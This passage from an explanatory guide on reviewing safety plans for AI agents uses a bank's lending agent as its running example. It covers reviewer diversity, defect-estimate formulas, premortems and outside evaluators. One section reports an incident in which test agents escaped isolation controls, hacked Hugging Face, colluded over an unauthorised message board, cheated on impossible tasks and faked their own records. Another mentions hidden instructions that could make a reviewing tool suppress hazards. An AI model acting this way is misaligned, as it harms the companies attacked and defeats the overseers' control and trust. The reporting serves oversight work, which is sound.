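The nuclear power study examined which kinds of difference matter. The researchers recruited 23 engineering students at Ohio State University and taught them two ways to inspect a requirements document. In the first, a student answers yes-or-no questions from a checklist while reading the document. In the second, the student builds a model of the system the document describes, and software runs the model through many scenarios to expose errors.

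The researchers had each student work alone, then combined the students' lists of defects to simulate teams. For documents of medium length, teams of four using only checklists missed 32% of the defects, teams using only the modelling method missed 15%, and teams with two students using each method missed 4%. The modelling method was better at finding missing and superfluous requirements, while the checklist was better at finding incorrect ones.

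Mixing students of computer science with students of electrical engineering made no significant difference. The researchers think this is because all the students had received the same training and used the same documents. They suggest that some reviewers could instead talk directly to the people who need the system. In one group using checklists, an average student missed 39% of the defects. The researchers estimated that missing knowledge accounted for 34 of those 39 percentage points and simple lapses for the other five. They inferred these causes indirectly, but if they are right, asking the same person to check again will uncover few of the missed defects.

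Because the imaginary teams reused the same 23 students many times, the results are less certain than the study's significance tests imply. Still, an older experiment supports giving reviewers different methods. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, 48 graduate students worked in teams of three. Teams did better when each reviewer followed a procedure for finding a particular class of fault than when everyone used a checklist or no method. Later experiments of this kind have had mixed results, with checklists doing better on some documents.

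For the bank, a reviewer's job title matters less than what the person knows and how they search for failures. Two loan officers might both be useful if one traces the process from start to finish and the other works backwards from the worst complaint she remembers. A lawyer and an engineer may add little to each other's reviews if they read the same summary and use the same checklist.

### Estimating what everyone missed

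Two reviewers' separate lists can also be used to estimate how many failures both of them missed. Suppose one reviewer lists 20 failures and another lists 15, with six in common. The second reviewer found six of the first one's 20, or 30%. If those 20 are typical, she also found about 30% of all the failures, so the total is about 15/0.3 = 50. Together the lists contain 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different failures, so about 21 are on neither list.

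*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the method to biologists, who catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones they catch the next time. If one list has *n*₁ failures, the other has *n*₂, and *m* failures appear on both, the estimated total number of failures is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

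The estimate assumes that reviewers work independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. It is too low when reviewers are similar, because their shared habits increase the overlap between their lists. Suppose there are 80 failures. Two bank employees each have an even chance of spotting any of 40, but neither knows enough about debt or fraud to spot the other 40. Each lists about 20, with about 10 in common, so they estimate a total of 40. Together they have listed 30, so they think 10 remain when there are 50.

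Very different reviewers can cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If a fraud investigator lists 20 failures and a debt adviser lists 15, with only one in common, the formula estimates 300 failures in total. If the lists don't overlap, it gives no estimate. Porter and colleagues considered the method for their inspections at Lucent and rejected it partly because reviewers often found completely different defects.

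Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on real inspections. Most gave estimates that were too low, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. They recommend a version called the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, the jackknife takes the number of different failures found by *k* reviewers and adds (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number that only one of them found. If five reviewers find 30 different failures, including 12 that were each found by only one reviewer, the estimate is 30 + 12 × 4/5, or about 40.

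A manager could also ask the reviewers what share of the failures they think they have found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors' guesses had a median error of zero, though individual guesses can be badly wrong and nobody can check the reasoning behind them. The bank might use both methods and treat the higher estimate of missing failures as a reason to recruit another kind of reviewer. It shouldn't stop reviewing just because five colleagues give a low estimate.

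### Two hospital teams analyse the same process

Planted faults in a software document are an artificial test. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) checked the work of two teams who had separately analysed a real process: how hospital staff prescribe, give and monitor two powerful antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams were staff from two hospitals in the same English trust. They used failure mode and effects analysis, in which people map a process, list what could go wrong at each step, and score each failure.

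Both teams divided the process into much the same steps, and each identified 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The overlap formula would put the total number of failures near 147, of which the teams had listed 83. This estimate is rough because people can describe one failure in several ways, but it suggests that each list was much less complete than the team that wrote it probably thought.

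The researchers also compared the lists with 22 relevant incidents from the previous three years in the trust's reporting system. Thirteen were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had thought of. Nurses and doctors surely knew that patients sometimes miss a dose, so the gap was probably due more to how the teams searched than to what they knew. They may have concentrated on how staff could do each step wrongly and overlooked that someone might skip it.

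After two teams had finished their work, Shebl and colleagues invited 56 other professionals to comment on the results, and three replied. One of them, a senior doctor, quickly pointed out important omissions, such as checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age, though this is only one reader's opinion.

The scores were no more reliable than the lists. Teams multiply scores for severity, probability and difficulty of detection to decide which failures to deal with first. The two teams gave very different scores and would have set different priorities. The multiplication is also unsound, because a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the product for a failure that scores 3, 8 and 8, but only 24 for one that scores 8, 3 and 8. A team reviewing an agent would do better to discuss the worst failures directly than to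 rank them by multiplying scores.

### Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

Group discussion is a surprisingly poor way to combine what several people know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the candidate with the best record. In other groups, each member saw only some of this candidate's merits. Those groups still had all the information between them, but fewer than a quarter of them chose the best candidate.

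The detection formula helps explain this. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. If all four know a fact, there is a 76% chance that somebody mentions it. If only one knows it, the chance is 30%. Discussion therefore favours facts that everyone already knows, which the group least needs to hear. People may also repeat shared facts because others nod when they hear them.

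People in a loan review are listing failures rather than choosing a candidate, but their knowledge is divided in the same way. Everyone in the room has heard about biased algorithms, but only the debt adviser knows about partners who press people into borrowing. If the meeting begins with open discussion, the group may spend 40 minutes on bias and never hear from her.

Studies of software inspection have consistently shown that reviewers find few new defects in meetings. Porter and colleagues describe an earlier study of 50 design inspections in which reviewers found only about 5% of the defects for the first time in the meeting. Another estimate was about 25%. In an experiment with graduate students, the defects that reviewers had found alone but never reported at the meeting offset the new ones found there. Meetings are still useful for rejecting mistaken suggestions, deciding what to do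 about the rest, and reaching a common understanding of the plan.

### The premortem

People sometimes stay silent about a failure they have noticed. McDermott (2023) describes a class taught by the psychologist Gary Klein, who gave participants time to read the agenda and then asked for comments. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but explained them away, and nobody spoke.

Klein's remedy is the premortem, in which a group imagines that a project has already failed and explains why. Collins's *The premortem* describes the method as Klein published it in 2007. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or for political reasons. The members take turns reading out one reason each,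 starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all. The manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

A premortem makes it socially easier to criticize a plan. Someone who predicts failure in an ordinary meeting may seem disloyal, but in a premortem the leader has already declared that the plan failed, so a person who explains the failure well looks clever. In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for military planners. A member who had been silent until the premortem pointed out that the software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers knew a shortcut that would solve this but had been reluctant to mention it.

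As Collins points out, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who treated an outcome as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as merely possible. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the study doesn't support the claim, common in articles about premortems, that the technique makes people 30% better at predicting why projects fail. Klein himself cited the study when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

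In a later study of the premortem, Beth Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 university students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed either pros and cons or only cons. Their confidence also recovered the most after they proposed solutions. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and the study did not test whether the students found the plan's real weaknesses.

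Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others used ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics judged the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were creative and plausible, and they proposed more effective changes. The scenario was based on a historical case, and the premortem teams also found more of the severe, hard-to-predict problems that the original planners had missed.

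The result comes from one scenario and about 20 teams, so the bank can't expect an improvement of any particular size. But a premortem takes little effort, and the result concerns risks that really occurred. A premortem encourages people to say what they know but can't give them knowledge they lack, so five engineers imagining a disaster at the bank may just produce a longer list of engineering failures.

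### Tools for listing the harms of AI

Several research groups have built software to help developers think of harms outside their own experience. *RiskLens* (2026) describes some of the earlier tools. AHA! uses a language model to write examples of how a system's failures could affect particular people. As a developer wrote instructions for an AI model, Farsight (2024) found news reports of past incidents that resembled the new application, and suggested uses, affected people and harms that the developer could edit. Farsight's creators studied 42 people who were building AI prototypes and reported that participants became better at identifying harms on their own.

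Past incidents could have helped the hospital teams, who missed the most common type of incident in their own trust's records. But relevant incidents can be hard to find, because a search for reports about "loans" will miss an insurance tool that failed in the same way as a lending tool. *RiskLens* therefore compares a new product with past incidents by its technical, operational and user-facing features. With this method, the bank might find an insurer whose agent also misread phone photographs.

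Stories can broaden a reviewer's attention without suggesting answers directly. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had some participants read AI-generated stories about people using healthcare tools, then asked all of them about possible harms. Participants who read no stories gave 79.1% of their answers on privacy and well-being, while those who read stories spread their answers more evenly over all 17 types of harm in the study. A wider spread is useful for a first list, but it doesn't show that the additional harms were likely or serious.

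*ECHO* (2025) describes a more mechanical approach. A language model lists the stakeholders in a field, and the researchers pair each stakeholder with each type of bias to produce a short scenario. People and language models then choose which harms each scenario could cause. The bank could do something similar on paper by pairing each of the five kinds of analysis error with each of six affected people, which gives 30 questions. Many would be dull, but one would be what happens to a former wife if the agent treats her payments as the applicant's income.

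Tools that suggest risks give people ideas but also create work. In *Privy* (2025), people used a language model to help assess the privacy risks of new AI products. One participant read the model's suggestions and thought of another misuse, in which someone excludes a group from a message but forgets that others may pass it on. Others worried about relying too heavily on the model, and one complained about having to deal with seven to twelve suggested risks.

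It is also unclear how well these tools work for developers who don't want to use them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that people who volunteer for studies of responsible AI are more likely to already care about it, and that earlier studies didn't control for this. A developer who considers the plan a nuisance might accept the first few suggestions and stop there.

### Language models as reviewers

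A bank could ask a language model to review the plan directly. The model will reply in seconds, and its training data covers more kinds of accident than any loan officer has read about. But it has no experience of how this bank works, and a test on car safety suggests that this can weaken its review.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading language models on 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. The models had to describe how a fault could lead to harm and then assign the risk level that an international car safety standard prescribes. They often wrote plausible descriptions but were poor at assigning risk levels. The best model scored 0.261 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and counts rare risk levels as heavily as common ones.

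The models' hazard descriptions tended to omit details of the situation that determined the danger, and their risk ratings were often wrong about whether a driver could keep control. Wu and colleagues conclude that human experts should concentrate on these points. The equivalent at the bank would be judging whether an officer would notice an error on a busy afternoon, which depends on facts about the branch that the model doesn't have.

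Five reviews from the same model are not independent. They will vary, but all of them will miss anything absent from the model's training or from the bank's description. The same concern applies to Clarity's several AI "thinkers" if one model plays all of them. A model from a different developer may help somewhat, though companies train their models on much of the same text.

A reviewing model can also fail in the same ways as the agent. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool, built on language models, that its developers used to analyse the tool itself. The hazards it listed included instructions hidden in a document, which could make the tool suppress a hazard or treat it as less serious, and details from an earlier analysis leaking into the current one. A model can therefore identify some of its own weaknesses when asked, but people can't tell from its list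 which ones it missed.

The model is most useful as one more reviewer with its own list of possible failures. People should write their own lists before reading the model's, because a fluent list of 40 failures could anchor them more strongly than a colleague's rough notes.

### A review procedure

These studies support collecting separate lists first, then discussing them and recording a decision on each item. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on safety plans for AI agents, so the details below are partly judgement. Suppose the bank is about to extend its agent from one branch to five.

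1. **Choose reviewers who know different things.** The lending manager invites a loan officer, a fraud investigator, a debt adviser from a local charity, a member of the complaints staff and an engineer from another team. Companies may find it easier to ask five people from the same floor.
2. **Describe the agent without showing the list of failures.** The reviewers get the problem statement, the steps of the process and a list of what the agent may do. They need these to find anything useful, while the existing list might steer them towards failures that the bank already knows about.
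3. **Have each person write a list alone.** The manager tells them that it is next October and the bank has withdrawn the agent after a disaster. They have 30 minutes to explain what happened. Each starts from a different place, such as the attacker, the refused applicant or the last day of the month, and also considers what happens if somebody skips a step entirely.
4. **Combine the lists and count the overlap.** Someone other than the agent's builders merges duplicates and notes how many people found each failure. If the five lists contain 31 different failures, and 18 of these appear on only one list, the simple jackknife gives a total of about 45. The reviewers then read the existing plan and any list from a language model, and add whatever these bring to mind.
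5. **Discuss the failures that only one person listed before the others.** The person who listed a failure explains it before anyone argues about it. Otherwise the group will drift back to what everyone knows.
6. **Record a decision on every item.** The bank can change the plan, accept the risk, look for more information by a set date, or reject the item because it isn't a real failure. The record names whoever is responsible and includes any objection that remains.

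Part of the record might look like this:

| Failure | Listed by | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presses a partner into taking out a loan | Debt adviser | Change the plan: during the one-day wait before payment, the applicant can cancel by phone without giving a reason |
| Forged payslips copy the layout of a large local employer | Fraud investigator | Change the plan: add forged payslips to the hostile test documents before the second branch opens |
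| Agent approves a loan for someone who has just lost their job, because last month's salary is still in the statement | Loan officer, complaints staff | Find out more: the lending manager will check how often this happened in the pilot and report in two weeks |
| Applicants believe that a person approved their loan | Complaints staff | Reject: the approval message already says that software made the decision. The reviewer disagrees because few people read the message |

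The last row records an objection that the bank would have lost if it had rushed to reach agreement. If applicants later complain that they thought an officer had checked their finances, the bank will know that somebody predicted this and why the lending manager didn't act on the objection.

The procedure takes each reviewer about two hours. That is too long to repeat for every edited sentence, but it is modest when the agent is about to start lending money in four more branches. If time is short, the bank should shorten the discussion before it drops the separate lists. Reviewers could even email their lists and meet only about the items they disagree on.

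## Who reviews the plan in practice

The bank's lending manager invited five reviewers because they knew different things. In most companies, the first people to read a safety plan are the colleagues who must approve the launch. Customers and outsiders see it later, if at all. Each group has its own reasons for not raising concerns.

### Colleagues and leaders

Security staff can work out how an attacker would reach the agent. They are most useful before anyone grants the agent permissions, and they need a list of every account, tool and document it will be able to use. A description like "reads loan applications" is too vague to help them much. If the team waits until the week before launch to ask them, they know that a serious objection will make their colleagues miss the launch date, and some will raise only a minor one instead.

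A privacy officer who sees a sample of the engineers' detailed logs would notice that they will hold years of payments to and from people who never applied for a loan. She needs the sample while the team can still change what it records. A lawyer can explain what the bank must tell a refused applicant. Lawyers also know that a plan may be used in court to show that the bank knew about a risk, so they may prefer to raise the most serious risks by phone. The manager should ask the lawyer early how to record such a risk honestly, or it may be left out of the plan.

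Operations staff run the agent after its builders have moved on. They know, for example, that the vendor's support line closes at six and that the bank sends its payments at two in the morning. They will learn more from switching the agent off and restarting it than from reading the instructions, so the team should have them try it before the pilot. If they rank below the engineers, they may not call a design unworkable unless someone asks them directly.

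A leader may know something that none of these experts do, for example that the bank will close two branches next year and lose many of the officers who can read a loan file by hand. Leaders also have the authority to accept a risk that nobody can remove. The team should approach them when it has a short list of unresolved failures, with options for each, and before the bank announces a launch date. The list should describe the worst failures in plain words and include any objection that a reviewer still holds. If a leader sees only a list of passed checks, her signature doesn't mean that she has accepted the remaining risks.

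Leaders also affect what others are willing to say. If the head of lending opens the meeting by praising the project, she will hear fewer objections than if she speaks last. Her bonus may also depend on the launch, so it is better for someone other than the project's sponsor to accept the remaining risk.

### People who use the agent or live with its decisions

The loan officers know how people really use the agent. The team can show them a working screen with a mistake planted in the summary, then talk to them again after a few weeks of ordinary use, when they have developed shortcuts. But an officer who admits to approving files without reading them may get into trouble, and one who complains about the agent may seem to be only protecting her job. Someone other than their manager should interview the officers and report their answers without names.

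Applicants can tell the bank whether its letters make sense, but they are unlikely to criticise a bank that is still deciding whether to lend to them. The bank should ask them after the decision rather than rely on complaints. Suppose the agent's mistakes cause 100 wrong refusals. If one applicant in five suspects a mistake, and one in four of those complains, the bank will receive five complaints.

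People who never use the agent are the hardest to consult. An applicant's former wife can't complain if she doesn't know that the agent has read about her payments, and the bank can't ask her about it without revealing that he applied for a loan. The bank can instead talk to organisations that meet people in her position, such as a debt charity or a women's refuge. These organisations need a page in plain language about what the agent reads and decides, while the bank can still leave out some of the data or drop the idea. A charity that receives donations from the bank may hesitate to embarrass it, and an adviser who has signed a broad confidentiality agreement can't warn the people she represents.

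### How far companies consult outsiders

Official guidance strongly favours asking such people. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), Emma Kallina and colleagues compared that guidance with what companies do. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and the United Nations, to see what benefits the organisations expected from involving stakeholders. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten in depth about how their companies involve stakeholders.

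The guidance listed four main benefits of involving stakeholders: shifting some decision-making power to the people affected, understanding the setting in which a system will operate, anticipating risks, and improving public oversight. The companies involved stakeholders mostly for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with the law. Kallina and colleagues conclude that companies' existing practices contribute little to the guidance's goals.

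The survey relies on practitioners' own descriptions of their work, and 130 people can't represent a whole industry. Commercial research can also improve safety by accident. If the bank tests its screen with officers to save them time, it may find that they misread the recommendations. But a company that talks only to people whose money or approval it needs has no reason to contact the former wife.

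Lara Groves and colleagues found similar obstacles at AI laboratories in 2023, when they interviewed 12 industry practitioners and experts on participation. Interviewees generally thought involving the public was good, but they also called it expensive, worried about exploiting participants, and saw no incentive for companies to be open about it. The resulting efforts were piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions.

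### The charge of token participation

Some researchers think consulting people without giving them power can be worse than not consulting them, because it makes a finished decision look democratic. Mona Sloane and colleagues called this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first circulated in 2020. They distinguish a brief consultation from a long-term relationship in which participants share power. They also point out that people already do much unpaid and unacknowledged work for AI systems, such as labelling images to prove to a website that they are human.

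Fernando Delgado and colleagues (2023) examined published projects that claimed to be participatory and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They rank participation by how much control participants have, from being asked for opinions to owning the system. Most projects were near the bottom of this scale. Participants might comment on part of a design but rarely had a say in whether to build the system.

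A company can check whether this criticism applies by asking whether any answer from the participants could have changed the plan. If the bank has already signed a contract for the agent and announced the launch, the debt adviser can improve little beyond the wording of a letter.

One remedy is for the bank to send every reviewer a list of the suggestions it received, what it did about each, and why. This takes little work and makes it embarrassing to ignore everyone. But it doesn't prove that the bank acted on the suggestions that mattered, since a company can adopt twenty small changes and reject the only one that would delay the launch.

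Payment also affects who reviews the plan. The bank pays its engineers and lawyers for their time, and if it doesn't pay the debt adviser, it will mostly hear from people who can afford to work for nothing. But paid reviewers may worry about being invited back. Agreeing in advance on a fixed fee for a fixed number of meetings reduces that worry but doesn't remove it.

The strongest remedy is to let some reviewers block a launch. Companies already give this right to security staff or senior executives, and they could extend it to outsiders on a narrow question. For example, the debt adviser could stop the bank from introducing the agent at another branch until applicants can cancel a loan by phone. Critics could fairly object that she has no responsibility for the bank's losses and nobody elected her. A bank that dislikes vetoes can also choose a more agreeable adviser. A right to delay the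 launch until the bank's board answers in writing avoids some of these problems, though the delay will be short if the board has already made up its mind.

### What outside evaluators can find

An outside evaluator may have expertise that the company lacks. In 2025 OpenAI let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. Finding the attack required expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI agents.

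CAISI had access to the product before its release, which helped it understand the design, and it continued testing afterwards. Evaluators who see only the finished product have less time and less information. They also depend on the company for access, and often for permission to publish, so they have to consider whether a harsh report would jeopardize future invitations.

### Two reports on the Hugging Face incident

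In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model did most of this.

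OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research scientist study the agents' behaviour on its premises. Their joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen before then.

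The investigators had planned to stay for two days but spent six, over three visits. They started with about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a larger one based on a simpler search for any agent that had used a certain unauthorised message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. To check the new set, they chose 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them in the data. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

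About 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had previously believed that only one or two did. The 700 were among about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

According to the investigators, many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, a fault that the test's creators think affects 30–40% of its targets. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. This suggests that, besides securing the answers, a company should remove impossible tasks and watch for agents cooperating when they shouldn't. A company that thought the agents were after the answers might only have secured those.

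OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covered several subjects that the outsiders could not examine. It was meant to explain why the safeguards failed and how to prevent another incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes some of what it disclosed.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood Research's report |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | OpenAI's own systems, records and staff | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
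| Main subject | What happened, why safeguards failed and what OpenAI would change | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |
| Warning signs before the attack | Covered | Mostly out of scope |
| Agents' access to OpenAI's own infrastructure | Covered | Mostly out of scope |
| Control over publication | OpenAI decided what to publish | OpenAI could redact anything that was not public |

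OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs, so their report includes no independent check of whether the repairs would work. They also could not ask whether the incident was part of a pattern. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control".

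Even within their scope, the investigators had trouble with the evidence. OpenAI had deactivated the main research model, so they could not run it again. They had far too much to read in six days and gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Some agents had also tampered with their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all small and obvious tests, but the investigators might have missed a better fake.

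METR took no payment for the work, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Its private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations. METR's staff stand by their conclusions, but admit that while drafting and editing they kept in mind that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Few reviewers disclose this pressure, but others probably feel it too.

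The bank can copy the check on missing data. If it hires a fraud consultant and gives him 50 files to review, he will learn only about those files. He should choose the files himself from the full list of applications, then trace a few payments back to confirm that the list is complete.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The investigators arrived at OpenAI after the attack and had to familiarise themselves with the company. An embedded evaluator spends longer inside a company and has access to its systems, but works for another organisation. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this and spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes the use of outside auditors or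 evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise and be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that they also need deep access and the freedom to publish. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner.

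Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. At the second, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. METR is at the third level, with publishing rights similar to those at the second and access like an employee's.

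*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models are covertly working against their developers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities there. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

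Apollo's terms are very different from those of Anthropic's agreement with METR. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) give more details of Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, which may withhold some information |
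| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Approved employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
| Publication | No veto. Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information | Apollo publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can redact evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
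| Disputed redactions | METR can object publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo has six people working for four months, while Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values conversations with employees because "they help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

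These are useful projects by capable organisations, but they don't yet amount to the access Altman promised. As thezvi points out, none of the four has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, employees who have heard about the dismissals will think carefully before volunteering anything to an assessor.

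### Secrecy, speed and independence

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how more access can help reviewers. In May 2026, before the embedding began, METR (2026) concluded that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its claims about AI that automates AI research. Among other things, METR objected to weak evidence from a small survey. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing.

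The embedded team published its first results on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the information could help other developers move faster.

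METR's greater access therefore left outside readers with less of the evidence behind the conclusions. They have to trust METR, and the best reason to is that it has disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR can also say which redactions mattered, which at least tells readers where the gaps are. If a company's evaluators can't say this, the company could use a legitimate trade secret as an excuse to redact an awkward fact.

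The companies do have secrets worth protecting. An evaluator that works with several laboratories would be an attractive target for thieves, and METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August, though it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. At Anthropic, even METR researchers working with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This restriction protects Anthropic but leaves fewer colleagues able to catch the team's mistakes.

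According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full outside investigation of an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. Waiting that long for basic facts would be reckless if similar agents were still running. The six-day investigation at OpenAI gave the public some facts within about six weeks of the attack, but it did not cover the causes or the repairs. A sensible company would arrange a quick, narrow investigation followed by a slower one, and would sign the contract for both before any incident occurred.

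An evaluator's independence depends partly on who funds it. Anthropic directly funds Accenture, one of its evaluators, and the two companies already have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. METR avoids this conflict by relying on outside funding, and reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and no law requires them to invite the same ones back.

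The bank will have the same difficulties, on a smaller scale, with its fraud consultant. It can agree to pay him the same fee whatever he finds and let him report directly to the board, including about any files the lending manager refused to show him. But he will still know that the lending manager decides whether to hire him next year, unless the board takes over that decision.

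## Agreeing in advance how to respond to failures

All of the bank's reviewers could approve the loan plan and still expect different things to happen when the agent fails. The plan allows the lending manager to switch the agent off, but nobody has settled what would make her do it, how long she may take to decide, or who decides if she is unavailable.

### Finding out where people disagree

The manager can expose these gaps by describing an invented failure and having everyone write down a response before anyone speaks. Suppose the agent emails 30 applicants on a Saturday to ask for bank statements they have already sent. Each person writes down whether this is a failure, who should act first, and whether the bank should switch the agent off.

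The engineer, the head of complaints and the privacy officer have used the word "failure" in meetings for months without noticing that they mean different things by it. Given the same problem, the engineer calls it a bug and would fix it on Monday. The head of complaints calls it a failure as soon as one applicant phones. The privacy officer doesn't count it as a failure, because nobody's data has gone to a stranger.

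Their answers about who acts first are more worrying, because on a real Saturday they would all have waited for someone else. The loan officers expect the engineers to stop the emails, the engineers expect a call from the lending manager, and the lending manager assumes that the operations staff will already have noticed.

The heads of lending and complaints disagree about when to switch the agent off. The head of lending thinks 30 needless emails don't justify stopping a service that saves his officers hours of work. The head of complaints thinks applicants will mistake the emails for attempted fraud. Clearer definitions won't settle this, so someone with authority has to decide. That person can decide fairly more easily before anything has gone wrong, when nobody knows who will be blamed and there is time to check how many officers work on Saturdays.

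People may also agree too easily, because an imaginary shutdown has no consequences for them. The manager should therefore describe what a real one would disrupt and ask again. If switching the agent off on the last Friday of the month would make 60 applicants wait until Tuesday, some of those who voted for a shutdown may change their minds.

### The parts of a response rule

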